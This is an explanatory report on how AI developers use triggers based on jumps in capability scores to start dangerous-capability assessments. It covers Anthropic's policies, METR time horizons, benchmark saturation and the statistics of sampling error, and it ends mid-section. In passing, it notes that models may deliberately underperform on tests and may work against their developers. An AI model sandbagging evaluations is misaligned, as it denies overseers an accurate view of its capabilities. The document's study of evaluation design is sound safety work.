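# How reliable are triggers based on relative jumps in AI capability scores?

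## Rules that act when a model's capability jumps

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Thorough testing can take weeks and ties up scarce experts, so developers often run a less demanding check first to decide which models need it. One common check compares the new model with an older one. If the new model is much better, the company starts thorough testing. If it is only a little better, the company relies on what it already knows about the older model. This kind of rule is a relative-change trigger, which requires some action when a measure of capability rises by a set amount compared with an earlier value.

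In a hypothetical example, a company tests its model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way. The model gets 100 of the 200 questions right, so it scores 50%. A few months later, the company's next model gets 110 right and scores 55%. The company's rule requires a full assessment, a thorough and costly risk evaluation, when the score rises by at least 10% from the baseline, which here is the older model's 50%. The new score is 5 percentage points higher, which is 10% of 50, so the trigger fires. With 109 right answers, it would not have fired. If the rule had said "10 percentage points" instead of "10%", the new model would have needed 120 right answers to trigger the assessment.

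Both scores would have been somewhat different with another set of 200 questions. If the newer model is no more capable than the last but gets lucky on ten questions, the trigger raises a false alarm, and the company spends weeks on an unnecessary assessment. The trigger can also miss a real improvement. Suppose the new model would average 58% over an endless supply of such questions but gets only 108 of these 200 right. Its score of 54% is 8% above the baseline, so the trigger doesn't fire, although the real improvement is 16%.

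Both definitions depend on how large a rise matters, which can differ from the threshold in the rule. A company that worries only about real improvements of 20% or more might still set its trigger at 10%, because it would rather have some false alarms than miss a large improvement.

### Scores, inputs and rates

The made-up rule depends on a score. A company can also tie its trigger to something that goes into a model, usually compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Such a rule might require an assessment whenever a training run uses four times as much compute as the last one, regardless of the resulting model's score. Or the company can act when capabilities start to improve faster than they used to. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a rule of this last kind, which applies when the rate of progress doubles.

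Unlike a relative-change trigger, a fixed capability level does not depend on the older model. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) places a model in the risk tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR evaluates AI models, and the framework is a template for developers. If the fixed level in the made-up case were a score of 70%, both models would fall well short of it, but the relative-change trigger would still fire.

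Most published company policies are based on fixed capability levels. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on April 22, 2025, describes capability thresholds as a core component of these policies and lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework among them. Relative-change triggers usually determine when to test whether a model has reached a dangerous level, because testing is expensive.

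### Anthropic's "notably more capable" test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15, 2024, contained the most explicit version of this arrangement. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic would routinely test new and existing models to see whether any was "notably more capable" than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". If one was, a comprehensive assessment followed; otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary." If the preliminary assessment missed a notably more capable model, the comprehensive assessment could therefore never take place, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at their discretion.

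A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was that it was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as an increase of 4x or more in Effective Compute. This measure rises with better training methods as well as with more compute. If a company trains a new model with twice the compute of the old one, using methods that make each unit of compute go twice as far, the new model performs as the old one would have with four times the compute, and the increase is 4x. The test therefore measures performance, converted into units of compute. The conversion requires an estimate of how performance grows with compute, and Anthropic described tracking Effective Compute as an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

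The second condition was met once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The period had earlier been three months, but according to the changelog attached to Anthropic's 2026 policy, the shorter interval pushed teams to run frequent evaluations rather than more comprehensive ones. A trigger that fires too often can therefore make every assessment worse.

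The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a model that scored 50% had a full assessment, and the next three models score 54%, 58% and 62%. Each is less than 10% better than the model just before it, so a trigger set at a 10% relative improvement never fires if it compares each model with its predecessor. If it instead compares each model with the last one that was fully assessed, it fires at the second new model, which is 16% better.

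The comprehensive assessment was a large piece of work, which is why Anthropic wanted a gate in front of it. Its staff had to:

- map the ways in which attackers might misuse the model;
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not draw those skills out of it, using versions of the model without safety training that might hide them;
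- forecast how much further training and better techniques would raise the results before the next round.

The company hoped to finish within about a month of the trigger. If it could not show that the model was far enough below the dangerous levels, it would treat the model as having crossed them and strengthen its safeguards. This cautious default applied only to models that had met the trigger.

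Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 14, 2025 kept the same 4x and six-month conditions. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on July 8, 2026 has a looser test, which gives no figure for how large a capability jump must be. Anthropic now commits to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

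A parallel clause covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. It applies when such a model could pose risks, from automated research or from the model working against its developers, that "significantly exceed" those of every model already analysed in public. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining this. The clause compares risks, whereas the one for public releases compares capabilities, but Anthropic judges the size of the difference in both cases.

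The newer test is vaguer, but a miss probably does less harm. If a released model fails to set off the trigger, the next scheduled Risk Report still covers it, so the public analysis arrives some months late. The older policy had no scheduled reports, so only the six-month condition or the officer's discretion could catch a missed model.

### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

The industry generally calls these comparisons "relative capability assessments". The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for comparing a new model with previously evaluated ones to draw conclusions about its relative risk. Often the purpose is to clear the new model. A developer can argue that it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards have made safe, and that the same safeguards will apply. The assessment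 consists mostly of automated benchmarks and takes days. If it cannot clear the model, evaluators turn to slower methods. They test whether the model has particular skills that people would need to cause severe harm but currently lack, or they simulate large parts of an attack from end to end.

The Frontier Model Forum says the size of improvement that should prompt these further steps depends on how close the model is to a dangerous level. Far below that level, a modest rise on a benchmark may need no follow-up, since even a large measurement error would leave the model well short. Near it, a small rise could be meaningful. A trigger with one fixed percentage ignores this distance. In the made-up case, it treats a move from 50% to 55% the same whether danger begins at 60% or at 95%.

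Even so, the report says many developers may want fixed triggers. Developers can "prespecify levels of performance increase or timeframes" that start a fuller assessment no matter how far the model seems from the dangerous level. This guards against abilities that emerge suddenly and that benchmarks fail to show. The report gives no figure for the increase. It also notes that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while looking less capable on the usual benchmarks. A rule based on those scores would miss the change, whatever figure it used.

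Some developers also run light comparisons during training, called "leading indicators". They compare the results with the usual pattern of improvement from one generation to the next, and a large departure from it may justify an immediate investigation. Unexpectedly low results can also justify one, because the test setup may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

### The 25% margin in the Berkeley proposal

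In the UC Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggested treating a model as an intolerable risk if it provides "an absolute increase in adversary success probability of at least 25%" at any relevant stage of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the increase is absolute, this means 25 percentage points. They applied the same threshold to expert ratings of how accurate or complete an attack plan is.

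This rule compares people who have the model with people who do not, so the 25 points are a fixed level above a human baseline, not a jump between models. In the studies that Raman and colleagues had in mind, one group plans an attack using only the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts rate the plans. Suppose the internet-only group scores 30%. If an old model lifts its users to 50% and a new one lifts them to 55%, the new model reaches the 25-point margin, although it improves on the old one by only 5 points. If the old model lifts its users to 32% and the new one to 52%, the new model stays under the margin despite a 20-point jump between models.

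The paper does contain something closer to a relative-change trigger, though without a number. It recommends that developers respond to small lifts in capability with a broader or deeper search for risk, but it does not count such lifts as intolerable. Its example of a lift that is detectable but less than "significant" is a 10% increase on a single dimension such as accuracy. The paper also cautions against using earlier models as the only baseline for release decisions. If each release can be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can grow exponentially, and a company cannot take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has already published. This objection applies most to comparisons used to approve a model, and less to triggers that start a fuller assessment against fixed levels.

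### The European code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Two measures in its safety chapter, published on July 10, 2025, resemble the company rules. Measure 1.2 requires light evaluations throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points". The company chooses these points, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria, and must describe and justify them in its safety framework.

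Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report on a model it has already assessed, and repeat the full risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One such ground is that the model's capabilities "have changed or will change materially", for instance through further training, new tools or more computation when the model is in use. The baseline is the same model at an earlier date. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Samwald and colleagues attached no number to "materially".

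METR's template for companies that follow the code specifies one value the code leaves open, with light tests at each two-fold increase in effective compute. The template also lets a new model qualify for a lighter process if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within negligible margin of error". METR does not specify the size of this margin, which on a 200-question benchmark would determine whether many models meet the condition.

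### How many rules give a number

| Rule | Size of the jump | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024, kept in May 2025, since replaced | 4x Effective Compute, or six months of later improvements | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026, public releases | "Significantly more capable" | Published risk analysis |
| Anthropic, July 2026, internal models | Risks that "significantly exceed" earlier ones | Published risk analysis within 30 days |
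| Anthropic, July 2026, rate of progress | Double the earlier rate | Stronger safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum, described practice | Left to the developer | Fuller assessment |
| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 1.2 | Left to the developer | Light evaluations |
| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 7.6 | "Materially" changed | Full assessment |
| METR, template | Two-fold effective compute | Light evaluations |

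Three of these eight rules give a number for the size of the jump, and five leave it to judgement. Anthropic has replaced one of the three and another is only a template, so the only one left is the rule based on a doubling of the rate of progress. None of the eight uses a percentage rise in a benchmark score, so the rule in the made-up case is simpler and stricter than any in the table.

Rules without a numerical threshold are still prone to error. Someone deciding whether a model is "significantly more capable" will usually compare two sets of scores, and chance affects those scores just as it does under a numerical rule. But because nobody specified beforehand how large a gap would count, outsiders cannot tell a miss from a defensible judgement. With an explicit 10% rule, anyone who has the two scores can check whether it fired and work out how often it will fire wrongly.

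## How the scale and its limits change the size of a jump

A rule that requires a full assessment after a 20% relative rise in score applies equally to a rise from 10% to 12% and one from 80% to 96%. On a 200-question benchmark, the first rise means four more correct answers and the second means 32. If the baseline is above 83.3%, the rule can never require an assessment, because a 20% rise would take the score past 100%. For the 10% rule in the earlier example, the cut-off is 90.9%.

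Guessing distorts percentage increases near the bottom of the scale. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%. If one model scores 30% and the next scores 35%, the raw score has risen by 17%, but the margin over guessing has doubled, from 5 points to 10. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its average score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 30% implies that k is 6.7%, and a score of 35% implies that k is 13.3%.

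Real scores have shown the same effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, random guessing earns 25%. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4% and its successor GPT-3 scored 43.9% (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The raw score rose by 35%, but the margin over guessing rose from 7.4 to 18.9 percentage points, an increase of about 155%.

### Four ways to measure the same change

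Let p be the old score and q the new one, both written as fractions. There are four common ways to express the change:

- The percentage rise is (q − p)/p.
- The change in percentage points is q − p, multiplied by 100.
- The error reduction is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the old model's errors that has disappeared.
- The change in odds is the new odds divided by the old odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for every wrong one.

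| Old and new score | Percentage rise | Points | Error reduction | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 20% | 2 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 50% to 60% | 20% | 10 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 80% to 96% | 20% | 16 | 80% | 6 |
| 90% to 93.1% | 3% | 3.1 | 31% | 1.5 |

A model that scores 50% gets one answer right for every one it gets wrong, and a model that scores 60% gets 1.5 right, so its odds of answering correctly are 1.5 times as high. A model that scores 90% gets nine right for every wrong one. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 13.5, which corresponds to a score of 93.1%. Going from 90% to 93.1% therefore raises the odds by the same factor as going from 50% to 60%, although the score itself rises by only about 3.4%, compared with 20%.

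### Choosing a scale for a rule

Percentage increases are most meaningful when the score is low and measures how often something that people can attempt many times succeeds. If 1% of attempted cyberattacks succeed with the old model's help and 2% succeed with the new one's, the same number of attempts leads to twice as many successful attacks. Calling this a one-point increase would make it sound trivial. But a percentage rule requires a larger gain in points when the baseline is higher. On 200 questions, a 10% rule needs one extra right answer if the old model scored 5%, and 18 if it scored 90%. The trigger therefore becomes less sensitive as models get stronger, whereas a safety rule should become more sensitive.

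Percentage points don't have this problem. Ten points always means ten more successes per hundred attempts, so points suit a benchmark that closely resembles the harmful task. The Berkeley proposal uses a 25-point margin. But a 10-point rule cannot fire from a baseline above 90%, and it can miss important gains in reliability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%. Neither a 10-point rule nor a 10% rule would fire, yet if the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 67%.

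A rule based on error reduction would catch that change, since four fifths of the errors have disappeared. But it can miss large improvements in weak models. A model that goes from 10% to 30% has tripled its successes but removed only 22% of its errors.

The case for odds comes mainly from the theory of standardized testing. In item-response theory, a family of statistical models for exams, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. In the simplest version, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor. Imagine that a new model's odds are double the old one's. On a set of fairly easy questions, it might go from 67% to 80%, and on a set of harder ones from 33% to 50%. The percentage rise is 20% on the easy set and 50% on the hard set, so a company with a 30% rule would run a full assessment or not depending on which set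 it happened to use. On the odds scale, the two sets agree. (A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its overall odds will not move by exactly the same factor.)

Odds have drawbacks too. Few people think in odds, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds, as relatively unintuitive. Odds also magnify small differences near the top of a benchmark. On a 200-question benchmark, one more correct answer raises a score from 99% to 99.5% and roughly doubles the odds, and at 100% the odds are infinite.

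In the made-up case, the rise from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.22. A company could use that factor as its threshold instead of 10%. With a baseline of 90%, or 180 right answers, the trigger would fire at 184 right answers, whereas the 10% rule would need 198. The odds rule stays usable for strong models, but luck can produce those four extra right answers more easily than the ten needed to go from 50% to 55%. Odds are probably the best default when a benchmark roughly measures ability, and percentage points are better when the score directly estimates how often a harmful act would succeed. A percentage threshold is hard to defend unless all the scores are low and well above what guessing would give.

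### Saturated benchmarks

None of these scales helps if both models answer nearly everything correctly. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates strong models. Saturation often begins below 100% because some answers in the marking key are wrong. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

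With this lower ceiling, a percentage rule stops working even earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. A 10% rise would have required 95.0%, which is above the ceiling, so a 10% rule with GPT-4 as the baseline could never have fired, however capable later models became.

Faulty questions also make improvements look smaller on the error scale. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, which cut the raw error rate from 13.6% to 9.8%, a reduction of 28%. If both models lost the marks on every faulty question, their errors on valid questions fell from 7.1% of the test to 3.3%, a reduction of 54%. In that case, a company tracking the raw error rate would have measured about half of the real relative reduction.

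Scores on harder tests have also approached the maximum, and faster. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. With the first score as a baseline, a 10% rule would have fired at about 5.5%. With the latest score as a baseline, the largest possible rise is 2.5%, so the rule could not fire. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the tier as saturated and reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench.

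Models have also reached the maximum score on tests that bear directly on safety decisions. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 100% on the company's subset of Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. No later model can score higher, so a relative-change trigger that uses this subset, with Mythos Preview as its baseline, will never fire.

Anthropic has also dropped bounded research tasks, some of them long, which have a fixed goal and scoring method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview release, notes that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. With only three tasks, the next model's score can rise by 50%, from two tasks to three, or not at all.

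Even so, Anthropic's trigger did fire. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the model is "significantly more capable" than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the latest Risk Report. The advantage of a rule that relies on judgement is that Anthropic could consider everything it knew about the model, including its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. A rule tied to one benchmark already at its maximum score would not have fired.

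A benchmark can be saturated in one organisation's results but not in another's. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test built by the ARC Prize organisation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on semi-private tasks with the organisation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test. A score of 62.7% can still rise by a relative 20%, to 75.2%, but the same rise from 99.9% would take the score above the maximum of 100%.

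### METR's time horizon

A measure without a fixed maximum seems to avoid these limits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known one, METR's 50% time horizon. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between one second and about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then tested 13 AI models on them. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

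GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long, or that it completes half of every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

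A rise in time horizon from one hour to two is a doubling, and so is a rise from ten hours to twenty. A percentage rule treats these as equal gains, and in the simpler versions of METR's statistical model, they are. In those versions, if a model's time horizon is h and a task takes a person time t, the model's odds of success are (h/t) raised to some constant power. When h doubles, the odds on every task grow by the same factor, whatever h was before.

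Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve instead of assuming a straight line, and their version predicted the results on held-out tasks better. The relation was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task in this collection is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore raise the time horizon from two minutes to 30. This makes a jump from three minutes to 30 much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

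Today's best models have time horizons far beyond 30 minutes, so this flat stretch no longer matters to a rule about new releases. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow a straight line either. If there is another flat stretch at, say, 40 to 100 hours, a model could double its time horizon with little real improvement. They suggest that anyone worried about this could plot the estimated abilities themselves, which are on the log-odds scale. When they rescaled these abilities, the results were almost identical to METR's published time horizons.

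The time horizon also has a ceiling in practice. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because only the failures show the limit of its ability. The suite has few long tasks, and Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on them. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

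METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR computes such intervals by repeatedly resampling its existing tasks, so they do not account for how a model would do on longer tasks missing from the suite.

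If a company required a full assessment whenever the time horizon doubled, with Opus 4.6 as the baseline, a rise from 12 hours to 16 wouldn't trigger one, because it is an increase of a third. But 16 hours is the minimum in METR's estimate, and the true increase could just as well be threefold. The company therefore couldn't tell whether its rule required an assessment of a model that Anthropic described as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

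Errors in the human times matter less for a comparison between models than for a single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times are all too short or all too long, the old and new models' horizons shift together, and most of the error cancels in the ratio. A lack of difficult tasks, by contrast, mainly affects the newer model.

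### Replacing a full benchmark

Evaluators can and do write harder tests, but recent ones have not lasted long. MMLU came out in 2020 and was useful for about four years. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. METR released an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on January 29, 2026, and 14 weeks later warned about measurements above 16 hours. A company that runs a comparison every few months might have to drop a benchmark after using it to distinguish two or three generations of its models.

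Cost limits how far this can continue. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the total for one task to $32,000 and 640 hours. By comparison, all the human attempts behind the original 170 tasks took 2,529 hours. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to take part.

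If the company does get its harder benchmark, it will have a new model's score on the new test and an old model's score on the old one, and it can't calculate a rise from them. METR's change of suite gives an idea of the error that comparing them anyway would produce. When METR (2026) re-estimated earlier models on the enlarged suite, GPT-5's time horizon came out 55% higher than before and Claude Opus 4.5's came out 11% higher, although the models had not changed. A 10% rule that compared the new figures with the old ones would have required full assessments of both models.

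Running the old model on the new test as well removes the false jump, but the size of the real one still depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's is therefore about 2.4 to 3.6 times as large as it was under the old suite, even though METR measured all the models in the same way.

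A harder test can also put the old model close to the floor. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, was 13.4% when it came out in early 2025, so a 10% relative rise was 1.3 points. Kwa and colleagues note that its makers filtered the questions against the best models of the time. This biases comparisons with those models. Some questions will have passed the filter because a model got them wrong by chance, and the same model would get a few of them right on a second attempt. A new model that is no more capable can therefore beat the old one's score, which makes false alarms more likely.

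It helps to introduce the harder benchmark early, while the old one still separates models, and to run several models on both so the company can see how a jump on one corresponds to a jump on the other. If it waits until the newest models are all near the ceiling of the old test, the older models will be near the floor of the new one, and few models will have informative scores on both.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Software can check whether a program runs, and developers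 can train models on such checks, but no comparable test exists for choosing a good research direction. A large jump in scores on automatically marked tasks may therefore come with a much smaller improvement in judgement.

On one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If a company measured the share of useful designs, its baseline would be zero, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. The company would have to state its threshold in percentage points or as a fixed number of useful designs.

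## Sampling error in a score and in a difference

In the made-up case, the older model gets 100 of 200 questions right. Even if the grader marks every answer correctly, 50% is an estimate of what the model can do, because another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Language models also normally generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next.

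Statisticians solved most of the problem of sampling error long ago, but AI evaluators made little use of their work until recently. The usual starting point is now *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a huge, unseen pool of similar questions. Evaluators want to know the model's average score over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that average.

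For n unrelated questions, each marked right or wrong, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 200, this is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, here from 43% to 57%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

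### Question variance and answer variance

Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into question variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and answer variance, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. All of its variance is question variance. Another model has a 50% chance of getting every question right, so all of its variance is answer variance. After one run, both models have a standard error of 3.5 points. Evaluators would learn a good deal about the second model by running the same test again, but nothing new about the first.

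Real models fall somewhere in between. Averaging the marks from K answers to each question divides the answer variance by K but leaves the question variance unchanged. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the question variance is 1/12. The answer variance is x(1 − x) for each question, which averages 1/6 over all the questions. The total variance is 1/4 with one answer per question, and with K answers it falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of that.

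Sampling two answers per question therefore cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On 200 questions, the standard error drops from 3.5 points to 2.9 with two answers and 2.5 with four, but never below 2.0. Using 800 different questions with one answer each would require as many answers as sampling four for each of the 200 questions, and would reduce the standard error to 1.8. But experts have to write new questions, while repeated answers only need computing time.

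On some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can eliminate answer variance by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, as the strongest ones now do. Evaluators could also lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Miller advises against this because it can turn answer variance into question variance, which repeating the questions doesn't reduce. It can also change the average score, which in one of his examples is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. A company that lowered the temperature this way between two tests of the same model would measure a relative rise of 12.5%, enough to set off a 10% trigger.

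### The error of a difference

If two models take different sets of questions, their errors are independent and the variances add. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. In the made-up case, this is 5.0 points, as large as the measured rise from 50% to 55%. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about −5 to 15 points.

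A paired comparison gives a smaller standard error for the difference than an unpaired one. Both models answer the same questions, and the evaluators calculate the difference on each question before averaging. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂), where r is the correlation between the two models' marks across questions. It shrinks as r rises, and r is higher when the same questions are hard for both models.

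With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the gain in precision depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose both models get the same 80 of the 200 questions right and the same 70 wrong. Only the old model gets another 20 right, and only the new one gets the remaining 30 right. The scores are still 50% and 55%, but the standard error of the difference is now 3.5 points, and the interval runs from −2 to 12. If instead the new model got everything right that the old one did, plus ten more questions, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the interval would run from 2 to 8. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart, so the company needs to keep the old model's result on every question or run that model again.

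Miller understates the benefit in his own example. He takes two models whose scores on each question have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, and writes that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. But twice the covariance is 1/12, which leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third. (The same slip inflates the sample size that he calculates later.)

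He also invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how misleading a simple comparison can be. Galleon is 2.5 points ahead on MATH, a mathematics test, but 3.1 points behind on the programming test HumanEval and 2.7 behind on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Dreadnought therefore seems to win two tests to one. But the standard errors of the differences are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so the smallest gap, on MATH, is the only one that chance doesn't easily explain.

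Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these effects on more than 100,000 pairs of real models. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the standard error of a difference between typical models that score about 50% is 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Averaging many answers per problem without pairing also reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2. Similar models tend to struggle with the same problems, so pairing removes most of the question variance. Most of what remains is answer variance, which averaging can remove.

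Wang also suggests, as a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question, that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. In the made-up case, that would be 3.5 points, the same as in the version where the models disagree on 50 questions. However, the measurements all come from tests of correctness, and Wang did not correct for related questions.

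### Related questions

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, program or scenario. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions give less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same group, evaluators multiply the two marks' differences from the average score and add the products to the ordinary variance. The products roughly cancel out if marks within a group are unrelated, while a group whose marks are always identical counts as a single question.

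Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The clustered error implies that the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions in 250 groups, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the error only from 0.46 to 0.51, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each benchmark. The problem is probably widespread, since *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of dependence among questions in the results of more than 4,000 models on a popular leaderboard.

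Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often ordinary 95% intervals contain the true score when test problems share templates. The paper used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The intervals stayed about equally wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

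Corrections based on the test's own results also fail if there are too few groups of related questions. Qiu resampled whole templates, a common way to account for related questions. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, come from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks from two projects, the same kind of correction worked 53% of the time. With tasks from only one project it never worked, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ.

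To correct this, Qiu estimates the correlation within groups from earlier results and widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation. This brought the intervals' success rate back to between 93% and 98% on the small sets of templates. The rate reached only 76% with ten templates for a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

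Suppose the 200 questions in the made-up case cover 20 laboratory procedures, with ten questions on each. If ρ is about 0.74, as it was for the maths templates, the standard error of a score is 9.8 points instead of 3.5. If ρ is 0.037, as for the software projects, the standard error is 4.1. Pairing cancels the difficulty a procedure poses for both models, but not an improvement on one procedure alone. If the old model got every question about one procedure wrong and the new model has learned that procedure, the new model gains ten right answers, enough to set off the 10% trigger.

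### The error of a ratio

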